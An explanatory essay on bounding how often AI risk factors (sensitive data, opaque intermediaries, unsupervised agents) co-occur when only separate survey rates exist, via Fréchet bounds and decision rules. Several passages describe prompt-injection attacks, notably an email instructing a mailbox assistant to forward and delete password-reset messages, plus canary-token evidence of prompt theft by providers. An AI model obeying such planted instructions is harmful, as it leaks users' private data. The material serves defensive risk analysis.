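# Estimating how often AI risk factors occur together when only separate statistics exist

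## What separate surveys show and what they leave out

Surveys and usage studies of artificial intelligence mostly report risk factors one at a time. One study estimates how often people put confidential material into a prompt, and another estimates what share of firms let AI systems act without asking first. Many of the harms that security researchers describe require several such conditions to hold in the same place at the same time, and there is usually no figure for how often they do. Estimating the combined figure from the separate ones is an old problem in statistics.

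In a hypothetical set of survey results about work sessions with AI systems, the user handles sensitive data, such as customer records or passwords, in 40% of sessions, an opaque intermediary is involved in 30%, and an agent runs without step-by-step approval in 25%. A session is one continuous stretch of use. A reader who has these three results wants to know how often all three conditions occur in the same session.

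An opaque intermediary is a service between user and model provider whose data handling the user cannot inspect, such as a reseller or a router that sends requests to the cheapest supplier. In 2026 the security firm Dragos traced about two thousand routes that prompts took to AI models, and several hundred included a system Dragos could not identify, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages, as well as producing text. Agent autonomy here means how far it acts without a person approving its steps.

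The three hypothetical percentages are all shares of sessions, so the session is their unit of analysis, which is the statistical term for the thing counted. Dragos's several hundred is a count of routes, and one busy route may carry more sessions than a hundred quiet ones, so the share of sessions can't be worked out from it. Counting larger units can also group factors that never occurred in the same session. Suppose a firm runs three sessions in a day. One handles payroll data, another goes through an unknown reseller, and in the third an agent tidies a public website unsupervised. A survey of firms would record all three factors for that firm, even though no session had more than one.

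### What the percentages fix

A factor's marginal prevalence is the share of cases that have it, whether or not they have other factors too. The joint prevalence of several factors is the share of cases that have all of them at once. The word "marginal" comes from cross-tabulations, which are tables that count cases by every combination of factors and show the single-factor totals in the margins. The cross-tabulation below covers the first two factors for 1,000 sessions, with *x* standing for the number of sessions that have both.

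| | Opaque intermediary | No opaque intermediary | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data | *x* | 400 − *x* | 400 |
| No sensitive data | 300 − *x* | 300 + *x* | 600 |
| All | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The two surveys give the table's row and column totals but none of its four inner cells. If one inner cell, *x*, were known, subtraction would give the other three. The surveys are consistent with an *x* of 120, which makes the other cells 280, 180 and 420, and with an *x* of 250, which makes them 150, 50 and 550.

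If the two factors were independent, the overlap would be 120 sessions. Independence means that the joint prevalence equals the product of the marginal prevalences, here 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12. Sessions with sensitive data would then go through an opaque intermediary as often as other sessions do, since 120 of 400 and 180 of 600 are both 30%. This is an assumption about how workplaces behave, and it could be wrong in either direction. Firms with a lot to protect may forbid unvetted services, which would push the overlap below 120. Or the employees who paste in customer records may be the same ones who use whatever cheap tool they found, which would push it above 120.

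Multiplying two separate shares can underestimate how often two things occur together. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026), a paper on simulating survey answers with a model, gives an example from household finance in which the shares of people with credit-card debt and with a car loan were known separately. Given only those shares, the overlap could be anywhere from 0 to 40.6%. The observed overlap was 28.0%. The upper limit equals the smaller share, so that share is 40.6%. The lower limit can be zero only if the two shares add up to no more than 100%, so the larger share is at most 59.4%. The product of the two is therefore at most about 24%, which means that people with one of these debts had the other more often than independence implies.

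Adding a third yes-or-no factor raises the number of combinations to eight. The surveys supply four numbers, the total and three marginal counts, so four remain unknown. These can be the overlap of each pair of factors and the overlap of all three, which together with the survey counts determine every other cell. For example, the number of sessions with sensitive data and neither of the other factors is 400, minus the two pairwise overlaps that involve sensitive data, plus the triple overlap, which the subtraction removed twice. In general, *k* factors leave 2<sup>*k*</sup> − *k* − 1 numbers unknown, which is 1 for two factors, 4 for three and 26 for five.

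The next table fills in the eight cells for two imaginary workplaces of 1,000 sessions each.

| Sensitive data | Opaque intermediary | Agent without step-by-step approval | Workplace with independent factors | Workplace with clustered factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 30 | 180 |
| yes | yes | no | 90 | 40 |
| yes | no | yes | 70 | 30 |
| no | yes | yes | 45 | 10 |
| yes | no | no | 210 | 150 |
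| no | yes | no | 135 | 70 |
| no | no | yes | 105 | 30 |
| no | no | no | 315 | 490 |

Separate surveys of the three factors would give rates of 40%, 30% and 25% in both places. But all three factors occur together in 3% of sessions in one place and 18% in the other. The separate rates only limit this share to between 0% and 25%.

Larger samples do not solve this problem. Tabri (2026) points out in *Sharp Fréchet-Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation* that even when the marginal distributions of a whole population are known, they do not determine how the outcomes depend on one another. Surveying every session in the country, one factor at a time, would make the three separate rates more precise but would not provide the four missing numbers.

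*Generalized Fréchet Bounds for Cell Entries in Multidimensional Contingency Tables* (2017) defines a margin for any subset of the factors in a table, obtained by adding up over the other factors. A table of three factors therefore has three single-factor margins and three two-factor margins. A survey that asks about a single risk gives a single-factor margin. A two-factor margin would help, and a survey that asks the same people about two risks could give one if its publisher prints the cross-tabulation. A reader with all three two-factor margins would still lack the triple overlap.

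### Why the combination matters

In AI security, the damage often comes from risk factors occurring together, so adding up their separate risks without considering the overlap is not enough. The best-known statement of this is *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, a June 2025 post by the software developer Simon Willison. The three capabilities in the trifecta are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (any text or image that an attacker could control), and the ability to communicate externally.

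The attack works because language models follow instructions in the material they read and cannot reliably tell who those instructions come from. In Willison's example, an attacker emails an assistant that has access to a mailbox, asking it to forward the owner's password-reset messages to an outside address and then delete them. The mailbox is the private data, the attacker's email is the untrusted content, and forwarding is the external communication. If the assistant cannot send anything out, the instruction may still confuse it, but the messages stay in the mailbox. If it reads only mail from trusted senders, the instruction never reaches it. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated thefts of this kind, and says that vendors usually fixed them by closing the outward channel, which removes only one of the three capabilities.

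*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a literature survey, calls the pattern structural and says that better-worded prompts alone cannot fully resolve it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns it into a design rule with slightly different properties. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three abilities: to process untrustworthy inputs, to access sensitive systems or private data, and to change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or another reliable check should replace that approval.

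Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. For example, the agent may browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. If a log recorded only which properties appeared at some point in the session, the session would count as having all three, although they were never present together. So even the session can be too coarse a unit, and the right unit may be a single agent action.

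Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reported the most striking count of the trifecta, from a 2026 review that found it in 98% of 100 agent products. That figure doesn't measure how often the reader's three factors occur together, because the trifecta is a different set of factors.

Sensitive data and private data are nearly the same condition, but the other two pairs differ. Untrusted content concerns what enters the model, while an opaque intermediary concerns who handles the prompt on its way there. An intermediary that wants the data doesn't need to plant an instruction, because the user has already sent it the text. External communication is a capability, while agent autonomy depends on how closely people supervise the agent. One agent may send email only after a person clicks "approve", and another may work unsupervised on a machine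 with no network connection. Willison's three conditions describe how an outsider can trick an agent into stealing data. The three factors in the hypothetical surveys describe how confidential material can reach a party the user knows nothing about, with nobody checking what the agent sends. An intermediary that tampered with the model's replies could also steer such an agent, which is another reason the overlap matters.

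Autonomy is also a risk factor by itself. A Google paper on agent security, which Willison quotes, lists rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data as the two main concerns and links greater autonomy directly to greater risk.

### Exposure and harm

All the percentages so far measure exposure, the share of cases where the conditions for harm are present. The prevalence of harm is the share of cases where the harm took place, and it can be far smaller. If all three factors occurred together in 3% of a million sessions, 30,000 sessions would be exposed, and if one in a thousand of those ended in a theft, there would be 30 thefts. A later count of 60 thefts could mean that exposure had doubled or that thieves had become twice as good at exploiting it, and a researcher would need the joint prevalence to tell which.

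The Dragos test shows how loosely exposure and theft can be connected. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (HD Moore, 2026) describes how the firm seeded two million prompts with canary tokens, fake secrets that no legitimate system has any reason to use, so an attempt to use one reveals that somebody has read the prompt. Every prompt carried a secret, so all of them were exposed by design, and Moore reports breaches at three providers. According to KBY Technologies, the thieves in the largest breach took about two hundred cloud-account keys. Dragos had put each key in a single prompt and sent all of those prompts to the same provider within a few brief periods in late October. The thieves got everything that Dragos sent there in those periods. The rate of theft depended on the provider and the hour, so an average over all two million prompts would not have predicted it.

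In the same test, between July and October, a Chinese AI lab that Dragos did not name followed the planted links in over half of the prompts that Dragos addressed to its models. The share was about two-thirds among prompts marked for no data collection or for zero data retention, a setting that is supposed to mean that nobody stores the prompt. Anyone surveying such incidents would have to decide whether to count this as harm or only as a broken promise. In response to the test, OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests to a pool of outside providers, announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve models). Some of the 125 belonged to providers that the researchers had flagged, and OpenRouter included others as a precaution,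 so the number is not a clean measure of exposure or harm.

Harm is also the harder of the two to detect. A canary token sends an alert only when someone uses it, so a thief who copies a prompt and does nothing with it leaves no trace. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026), the review of 100 agents, warns against treating a clean record as evidence of safety, because the products with the most known vulnerabilities are often just the ones researchers have examined most.

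The rate of harm among exposed sessions can change while exposure stays the same. Willison (2026) discussed a test, commissioned by Anthropic, in which none of 720 planted-instruction attacks succeeded against its newer models when they ran in a mode that automatically approves or blocks actions. He wanted more independent confirmation and described an attack through a malicious software package that he doubted the mode could stop. He also reported a study of 1,053 paid developers in which only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command hidden among ordinary permission requests. Nominal human supervision may therefore protect less than the 25% figure suggests, and unsupervised sessions may be less dangerous than they sound, depending on what replaces the person.

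Suppose the reader wants to know only about exposure, meaning how often the three factors occur together. People who work with such figures disagree about what can be concluded from separate rates of 40%, 30% and 25%. Some think the rates establish only a range of possible joint prevalences, so analysts should report that range. Others think an analyst can reach a single estimate by modelling how the factors are related, either by assuming independence or by using what is known about subgroups. A third group thinks the joint prevalence has to come from records that note all three factors for the same sessions.

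## The first view: report the range the percentages allow

People who would report only a range can work it out from the cross-tabulation of 1,000 sessions in which *x* sessions have both sensitive data and an opaque intermediary. The inner cells hold *x*, 400 − *x*, 300 − *x* and 300 + *x* sessions, and none can be negative. The first and third cells limit *x* to between 0 and 300, and the other two add no tighter limit. So the joint prevalence of the two factors is between 0% and 30%.

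The same reasoning works for any two marginal prevalences *a* and *b*, written as fractions. The cells become *x*, *a* − *x*, *b* − *x* and 1 − *a* − *b* + *x*, and since none of them can be negative,

max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ *x* ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

where "max" means the larger of the two numbers and "min" the smaller. These limits are the Fréchet bounds, the lowest and highest joint prevalence that the marginal prevalences allow. The upper one is common sense: the sessions with both factors can't outnumber the sessions with the rarer one. The lower one rises above zero only if the two shares add up to more than 100%, because then the two groups are too big to avoid each other.

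With three factors, the upper end is the smallest of the three shares. For the lower end it is easier to count what sessions lack, which is how *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) proves the result for any number of factors. The proof uses Boole's inequality, which states that the share of cases with at least one of several properties is at most the sum of the separate shares. A session misses out on the full combination only if it lacks at least one factor, so the share that misses out is at most (1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*) + (1 − *c*). Subtracting that from 1 leaves *a* + *b* + *c* − 2, and the bounds are

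max(0, *a* + *b* + *c* − 2) ≤ joint prevalence ≤ min(*a*, *b*, *c*)

With *k* factors, the number to subtract from the sum is *k* − 1.

Lewis Carroll set a version of this problem in *Chelsea Buns*, a chapter of *A Tangled Tale* (1885). In a group of old soldiers, 70% have lost an eye, 75% an ear, 80% an arm and 85% a leg, and the reader has to find the smallest possible percentage who have lost all four. A hundred such men have 310 injuries between them. Three injuries each would account for 300, and the other ten must go to men who already have three, so at least 10% have lost all four. The formula gives the same result, 3.10 − 3 = 0.10.

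The shares in the hypothetical AI surveys are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25. They add up to 0.95, which is less than 2, so the lower end of the range is zero. The upper end is the smallest share, 25%. Someone who reports only the range would write "between 0% and 25%" and leave out the 3% that comes from assuming independence.

### Why the range can't be any narrower

Workplaces that have these three rates and an overlap of 0% or 25% are easy to construct. If none could exist, analysts ought to report a narrower range. Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, pictures each factor as a layer covering part of a line, and the same picture works for 1,000 sessions numbered in a row.

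The overlap reaches the upper end of the range when every layer starts at session 1. Sensitive data then covers sessions 1 to 400, the opaque intermediary 1 to 300, and the unsupervised agent 1 to 250, so all 250 agent sessions have the other two factors as well. The overlap reaches the lower end when the layers are laid end to end, with sensitive data covering sessions 1 to 400, the intermediary 401 to 700, and the agent 701 to 950. No session then has more than one factor, and 50 sessions have none. Both workplaces would produce the same three survey results.

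Every count between 0 and 250 is possible too. If the agent layer starts in the arrangement with 250 triple sessions and slides right one session at a time, the overlap stays at 250 until the layer reaches the end of the intermediary layer, then falls by one session per step to zero. Statisticians call bounds like these sharp, meaning that the same information can't support a narrower range.

When the three shares add up to more than 200%, the lower end of the range depends on how many sessions lack each factor. If the rates were 90%, 85% and 80% of 1,000 sessions, then 100, 150 and 200 sessions would lack the respective factors. If no session lacks more than one factor, those groups total 450 sessions, and the other 550 have all three factors, the lowest possible number. The upper end is 800, which occurs when the sessions lacking the first or second factor are all among the 200 that lack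 the third.

An identity in Tabri shows what raises the real figure above the lower limit. The joint prevalence of three factors equals *a* + *b* + *c* − 2 plus the average number of factors a session lacks beyond the first. In the imaginary workplace with independent factors, 450 sessions lack two factors and count once, and 315 lack all three and count twice. The total is 450 + 630 = 1,080, or 1.08 per session, and adding that to 0.95 − 2 = −1.05 gives 0.03. In the clustered workplace, 250 sessions lack two factors and 490 lack all three, which makes 1.23 per session and a joint prevalence of 0.18. So for the same three rates, a workplace with more sessions that have no risk factor must also have more sessions with several. Nobody can compute this average from separate surveys, because it requires the cells that the surveys leave empty.

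Augustus De Morgan, a British logician, discussed this result in *Formal Logic* (1847). In his example, most men in a company have coats and most have waistcoats, so some must have both. George Boole credited the lower limit to De Morgan and extended the method to other logical combinations in *The Laws of Thought* (1854). *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, an early textbook, recommends both classics but warns students that they will find them hard to follow. Tabri credits the modern version to Wassily Hoeffding (1940) and Maurice Fréchet (1951). Salako credits Theodore Hailperin with using linear programming to bound the probability of any combination of yes-or-no events.

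Fréchet's theorem also covers quantities on a scale, such as a score for how sensitive a prompt is. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) describes the upper limit for two scores as the case where both rank cases in the same order, and the lower limit as the case where they rank them in opposite orders. Three scores can't all rank cases in opposite orders to one another. So with three or more scores, some population reaches the lower limit for any one choice of cut-offs, but there may be no single population that reaches it for every choice. This complication doesn't arise for factors that are simply present or absent.

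### When the range is wide and when it is narrow

The next table shows the range for a few sets of rates, with the independence figure alongside.

| Three marginal prevalences | Lowest joint prevalence | Highest joint prevalence | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 25% | 0% | 25% | 3.0% |
| 70%, 65%, 60% | 0% | 60% | 27.3% |
| 95%, 90%, 25% | 10% | 25% | 21.4% |
| 90%, 85%, 80% | 55% | 80% | 61.2% |

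The lower end of the range is above zero only when the three shares add up to more than 200%, an average of more than two-thirds each. With five factors, the average would have to be more than 80%. So the lower end is usually zero for lists of risk factors that each affect a minority of sessions, and adding more such factors can't change that.

But not every factor has to be very common for the minimum to be above zero. In the row with 95%, 90% and 25%, at most 5% + 10% = 15% of sessions lack sensitive data, an intermediary or both. Unsupervised agents run in 25% of sessions, so at least 10% of sessions must have all three factors. This pattern may be realistic in some industries. For example, if nearly every session in a hospital involves patient data and the hospital buys all its AI access through one reseller, the share of sessions with all three factors is close to the share with unsupervised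 agents.

The range is widest when the factors occur at moderate rates. For example, three factors that each occur in two-thirds of sessions could occur together in anywhere from 0% to 67% of sessions.

Sometimes harm needs only two of the three factors. Salako's formulas also cover the share of cases with at least some number of factors, and for the hypothetical surveys, the share with at least two is between 0% and 47.5%. The upper end comes from a count like the one for the soldiers. The 1,000 sessions contain 950 occurrences of a factor, and each session with two or more factors accounts for at least two of them, so there can be at most 475 such sessions. How much the missing information matters depends on which combination causes the harm. The two imaginary workplaces have similar numbers of sessions with at least two factors, 235 under independence and 260 under clustering, but very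 different numbers with all three, 30 and 180.

### Rare factors

A narrow range can still leave the important question unanswered. Suppose an agent can move money in 1% of a bank's sessions and runs without step-by-step approval in 25%. The joint prevalence is then between 0% and 1%. But the bank's risk officer will probably want to know what share of the agents that can move money run without approval, and that could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Out of 1,000 sessions, an agent can move money in 10 and runs without approval in 250, and the 250 could include all ten or none of them.

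In general, the share of cases with the rare factor *a* that also have the common factor *b* lies between max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)/*a* and min(*a*, *b*)/*a*. When *a* is 1%, the lower end stays at zero unless *b* exceeds 99%, so even a very high rate of unsupervised work may not guarantee that any money-moving session is unsupervised. If 99.5% of sessions ran without approval, at least half of the money-moving ones must have done so. The reverse share has a much narrower range, with between 0% and 4% of unsupervised sessions able to move money.

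A one-point range can also cover many sessions. A company with ten million sessions a year would have between zero and 100,000 in which an unsupervised agent could move money, and assuming independence would give 25,000. For two factors that each have a prevalence of 1%, the product is 0.01% and the upper end of the range is 1%, a hundred times higher. When the factors are rare, the independence figure is always near the bottom of the range, so an analyst who multiplies can underestimate by much more than they can overestimate.

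Chaining statistics doesn't get around this. Even if most money-moving agents run through a gateway and most gateway traffic contains sensitive data, it doesn't follow that some money-moving agents handle sensitive data. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* warns readers to be careful with arguments of this form. Suppose 80 of 100 money-moving sessions go through a gateway, and 300 of 400 gateway sessions contain sensitive data. The 100 gateway sessions without sensitive data could include all 80 money-moving ones, so there may be no overlap between money-moving sessions and sessions with sensitive data.

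### Sampling error

The range so far treats the three rates as exact, but surveys estimate them from samples. If 1,000 randomly chosen respondents each report on one session, and 25% of them report an unsupervised agent, the usual 95% margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points. A careful analyst would therefore report a range of 0% to about 28%.

The lower end is more sensitive to sampling error when it is above zero, because it combines the errors of all the surveys. For rates of 90%, 85% and 80%, each from a separate sample of 1,000, the margin of error on the sum is about 3.8 points. The range widens from 55% to 80% to roughly 51% to 82%.

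A sample of 100,000 would shrink the margin on the 25% figure to about 0.3 points. The range would then be 0% to 25.3%, hardly narrower than before, because the bigger survey still asks about one factor at a time. The joint prevalence is partially identified, meaning that the data can only limit it to a range, however large the samples. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, traces the formal distinction between this problem and sampling error to the economist Tjalling Koopmans in 1949. Identification requires better data, because more data of the same kind reduce only sampling error.

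Maia Polo, Maity and colleagues (2023), in *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty in a machine-learning problem. They wanted to estimate the accuracy of a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) without having the correct answers for the test items. They could observe how the items pair with rough, automatically generated labels, and could estimate how those labels pair with the correct ones, but they could not observe items and correct answers together. They computed Fréchet bounds on the accuracy and put a separate confidence interval around each bound. As the sample grows, the intervals shrink, but the distance between the bounds remains. In many of their cases, the bounds were still good enough to choose between classifiers.

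Missing answers also widen the range. Suppose a fifth of the people in the agent survey don't reply, and 25% of those who do reply report an unsupervised agent. If nothing is known about the people who didn't reply, the true share could be anywhere from 20% to 40%. Manski shows that the width of such a range always equals the share of missing answers. The upper end of the range for all three factors together would then rise to 30%, because the opaque intermediary's 30% would be the smallest of the three maximum shares.

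### The case for stopping at the range

As Tabri notes, the bounds hold only if the three shares describe the same population. The main argument for reporting only the range is that it requires no assumption about how the factors relate. Any single number between 0% and 25% adds a claim about the overlap that can't be tested with the three surveys.

Manski is probably the best-known defender of this approach in economics. He describes the trade-off as a Law of Decreasing Credibility, under which stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. People with different beliefs can also agree on a range based on weak assumptions. Two security officers who disagree about whether sensitive data tends to stay out of unvetted services or end up in them would argue about a figure of 3%, but neither could object to "at most 25%".

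Manski also thinks that researchers are constantly tempted to do otherwise, because colleagues reward strong new findings and the public rewards simple answers. "3%" makes a better headline than "0% to 25%". But if someone got the 3% by multiplying three survey results, its precision comes from the multiplication, not from the surveys.

### Deciding with a range

A firm doesn't always need to know the joint prevalence exactly to act on it. If one exposed session in a thousand ends in a theft, as assumed earlier, and each theft costs $20,000, an exposed session costs $20 on average. A vendor offers a control that would prevent these thefts and charges for every session, exposed or not.

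If the control costs $6 a session, it pays for itself only when more than 30% of sessions are exposed. The joint prevalence is at most 25%, or 28% after allowing for sampling error, so the firm can turn the offer down without learning more about the overlap. In a workplace with rates of 90%, 85% and 80%, at least 51% of sessions are exposed after allowing for sampling error, and the firm should buy the same control at the same price. Decision theorists call the worse option in each case dominated, because another option does at least as well whatever the true overlap is, and sometimes better.

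At prices of $2 and $3, the break-even points are 10% and 15%. Both are inside the range, so the range alone no longer shows which option is better. Manski discusses two rules for such cases. Maximin picks the option with the best worst case. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice in hindsight. The table applies both rules to the range of 0% to 25%.

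| Price per session | Worst cost without the control | Worst cost with the control | Largest regret without the control | Largest regret with the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $5 | $2 | $3 | $2 |
| $3 | $5 | $3 | $2 | $3 |

A firm using maximin buys at both prices, since it considers only the worst case, in which all 25% are exposed. A firm using minimax regret buys at $2 but not at $3, because it also counts the money wasted if nobody is exposed. In a problem this simple, minimax regret leads to the same decision as acting on the midpoint of the range, 12.5%, although the firm need not believe 12.5% is the true figure.

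If the firm can apply the control to only some sessions, the minimax-regret choice is to split them. At the $2 price, Manski's formula gives a split with a random 60% of sessions under the control. The largest possible regret is then $1.20 a session, lower than for either all-or-nothing choice. An analyst who had assumed independence would have estimated a loss of only $0.60 a session without the control and advised against buying at either price. That advice would be correct in the independent workplace but wrong at both prices in the clustered workplace, where 18% of sessions are exposed and the loss is $3.60 a session.

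Neither rule makes a choice optimal, and Manski says only that choices made with them are reasonable. A cautious bank and a start-up short of cash could read the same range and act differently. Reporting the range separates that disagreement about risk from disagreement about facts.

### Are wide ranges useless?

The most common objection is that a reader learns almost nothing from a range of 0% to 25%. The statistician William Cochran made a similar complaint about missing survey answers. According to Manski, Cochran suggested in 1954, with Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey, that analysts consider the largest error that non-response could cause. By 1977 Cochran thought the resulting figures were too large to be useful.

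Defenders of ranges reply that the width of a range shows how much any single estimate depends on the analyst's assumptions. If two consultants work from the same three surveys and one reports 3% while the other reports 18%, the whole difference comes from what they assumed about the overlap. A client who has seen the range would know to ask about those assumptions.

The range also helps identify weak inferences from trends. Suppose the share of sessions with unsupervised agents rises from 25% to 35% in a year while the other two rates stay the same. The range for all three factors together goes from 0–25% to 0–30%. The joint prevalence may have risen, but it may also have fallen, for example because firms gave agents more freedom on public material and took it away wherever customer data was involved. A newspaper could not conclude from these figures that the danger from the combination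 is growing.

The width of the range can also help the firm judge how much a study of the overlap is worth. Regret is the gap between what the firm gets and what it would get if it knew the true overlap. With the $2 control and a million sessions, splitting the sessions 60–40 limits the firm's possible regret to $1.2 million, so a study can't be worth more than that to the firm for this decision. If the control costs $6, the study is worth nothing, because no result could change the decision.

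A better objection is that the ends of the range are often hard to believe. The true figure could be 25% only if every unsupervised agent session also involved sensitive data and an opaque intermediary, and 0% only if no session had all three. Hardly anyone who has worked in a large company would expect either, so a range that doesn't distinguish these extremes from 5% or 10% leaves out something people in the field know.

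This is a fair objection to ending an analysis with the assumption-free range, which Manski doesn't do. An analysis should start with that range. The analyst can then add evidence or assumptions one at a time and show how much each narrows the range, so that readers who reject an assumption can go back to the wider range that doesn't need it.

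## Narrowing the range with modest extra information

Analysts can often narrow the assumption-free range, even if they can't settle on a single figure, by using subgroup rates, surveys that ask about two factors at once, a limit on how strongly the factors go together, or an informed view of whether the link is positive or negative. In most of the examples here, 40% of sessions involve sensitive data and 25% involve agents without step-by-step approval. Those two rates alone put the overlap between 0% and 25% of sessions.

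### Rates for separate subgroups

Suppose half of all sessions are in regulated industries, such as banking and health care, and half are elsewhere. Each half is a stratum, a subgroup with its own known marginal prevalence for each factor. The table shows two sets of survey results that both average to 40% and 25%.

| | Sensitive data | Unsupervised agents | Possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, regulated industries | 70% | 45% | 15% to 45% |
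| Case A, other industries | 10% | 5% | 0% to 5% |
| Case A, all sessions | 40% | 25% | 7.5% to 25% |
| Case B, regulated industries | 70% | 10% | 0% to 10% |
| Case B, other industries | 10% | 40% | 0% to 10% |
| Case B, all sessions | 40% | 25% | 0% to 10% |

The Fréchet bounds apply inside each stratum, and the overall range runs from the average of the two lower ends to the average of the two upper ends, weighted by stratum size. In case A, the two rates in regulated industries add up to 115%, so at least 15% of sessions there, or 7.5% of all sessions, have both factors. In case B, unsupervised agents are common only where sensitive data is scarce, so there can't be much overlap in either stratum.

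Strata don't always narrow the range. If the rates were 50% and 30% in one half and 30% and 20% in the other, the range would still be 0% to 25%. The upper end falls only if sensitive data is rarer in some strata and unsupervised agents are rarer in others. The lower end rises only if the two rates add up to more than 100% in some strata and less in others.

*Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 1953 article by Duncan and Davis and derives the width of the range. Within a stratum, the width equals the smallest of four shares: sessions with the first factor, without the first, with the second, and without the second. For regulated industries in case A, the smallest is the 30% without sensitive data. So a stratum adds little uncertainty if either factor is present in nearly all or nearly none of its sessions.

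Many strata don't help if each one mixes the groups being compared. Elzayn and colleagues used COVID-19 vaccination rates and Republican vote shares from 3,115 American counties to estimate the gap in vaccination rates between Republican voters and everyone else. Based on the bounds alone, the Republican rate could have been anywhere from 77.4 percentage points below everyone else's to 52.8 points above it.

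For all three factors together, the overall rates of 40%, 30% and 25% give a lower end of zero, but strata can raise it. Suppose a fifth of sessions are in finance teams, where the three rates are 95%, 90% and 80%. These add up to 265%, so at least 65% of finance sessions, or 13% of all sessions, have all three factors. The range narrows from 0–25% to 13–25%.

Sampling error in small strata makes the range look narrower than it is. Suppose each factor occurs in 25% of sessions in every stratum, so the upper end should be 25%. If each survey has only 20 respondents per stratum, the two estimates will usually differ by chance, and the formula always takes the lower one. The calculated upper end would then average about 19.5%.

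An analyst who uses strata has to assume that the rates are right and that both surveys define "regulated industries" the same way, but doesn't need to assume anything about how people behave. Of the four kinds of extra information, readers of AI surveys are most likely to find this one, because business surveys commonly break results down by industry, region or company size. But two publishers rarely use the same categories, and they tend to report the number of firms in each category, while the calculation needs each category's share of sessions.

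### Surveys that ask about two factors

Suppose three more surveys each cover a pair of factors. They find sensitive data with an opaque intermediary in 12% of sessions, sensitive data with an unsupervised agent in 10%, and an opaque intermediary with an unsupervised agent in 7.5%. A session with all three factors must have every pair, so the share of sessions with all three can't exceed the smallest of these figures. The upper end of the range drops from 25% to 7.5%, and the lower end stays at zero.

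Independent factors would produce exactly these pair figures, but that doesn't mean 3% of sessions have all three factors. Even if every pair looks independent, all three factors could occur together in no sessions, or in 7.5% of them.

Pair figures are more useful when the factors cluster. In the clustered workplace from the earlier table, the three pairs overlap in 22%, 21% and 19% of sessions. Of its 250 sessions with unsupervised agents, 210 also have sensitive data and 190 also have an intermediary. Those two groups total 400, which is 150 more than 250, so at least 150 sessions must have all three factors. The true share of sessions with all three is 18%. The next table shows how the range shrinks as pair figures are added.

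| What the analyst knows | Range for all three factors |
|---|---|
| The three single rates | 0% to 25% |
| Also sensitive data with intermediary (22%) | 0% to 22% |
| Also sensitive data with unsupervised agent (21%) | 3% to 21% |
| Also intermediary with unsupervised agent (19%) | 15% to 19% |

In general, the lower end is the largest result of adding two pair overlaps and subtracting the rate of the factor they share, or zero if every result is negative. The upper end is the smallest pair overlap or the share of sessions with either all three factors or none, whichever is smaller. Dobra, Fienberg and colleagues give both formulas in *Confidentiality Protection and Utility for Contingency Table Data*, but the signs in their printed lower limit are reversed.

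With more factors, or several overlapping tables, the analyst can find the range with a linear program. This is a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum when the unknowns must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns here are the cells of the full cross-tabulation, eight for three factors and 32 for five. Each published figure becomes an equation. With three factors, for example, a 25% rate of unsupervised agents means that the four cells with an unsupervised agent add up to 0.25. No cell can be negative. The computer then finds the smallest and largest values that the cell for all three factors can take.

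The same program can include a survey result with a margin of error, written as two inequalities, or bound a different target, such as the share of sessions with at least two factors. It also detects figures that can't all be true of the same sessions. If sensitive data overlaps with intermediaries in 22% of sessions and with unsupervised agents in 21%, then intermediaries and unsupervised agents must overlap in at least 3%. If a third survey found 1%, either the surveys covered different sessions or at least one of them is wrong.

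Much of the work on these calculations aimed to keep the ranges from becoming too narrow. Statistical agencies worry that publishing several overlapping tables will narrow the range for some cell enough to expose an individual's data. Dobra and Fienberg (2001), in *Bounds for cell entries in contingency tables induced by fixed marginal totals*, developed a faster algorithm for checking this before each release. Dobra and colleagues give the example of a painkiller trial with 193 patients, sorted by four variables into 24 cells. Three tables of three variables each fix four of those cells exactly, although 908 different full tables remain possible.

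To use pair figures, the analyst has to assume that all the surveys describe the same sessions. The questions also have to be about a single session, not a respondent's general habits. Publishers of AI surveys usually print only the single rates, so the analyst may have to ask for the pair table.

### A limit on how strongly two factors go together

Sometimes nobody has counted the pair, but people in the field are confident that the link between the factors is no stronger than a certain amount. The usual measure of strength is the odds ratio. The odds of a factor are the number of sessions with it divided by the number without it. The odds ratio for the two factors is the odds of an unsupervised agent among sessions with sensitive data, divided by the odds among the other sessions. If *a* and *b* are the two rates and *x* is the overlap,

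odds ratio = *x*(1 − *a* − *b* + *x*) / ((*a* − *x*)(*b* − *x*))

An odds ratio of 1 means that the factors are independent. As the odds ratio rises from zero towards infinity, the overlap rises steadily from the lower Fréchet bound to the upper one. Each odds ratio therefore corresponds to exactly one overlap, which the analyst can find by solving the equation for *x*. The table lists the solutions for rates of 40% and 25%.

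| Odds ratio | Overlap |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.6% |
| 1 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 13.2% |
| 4 | 16.2% |
| 10 | 19.7% |
| 100 | 24.1% |

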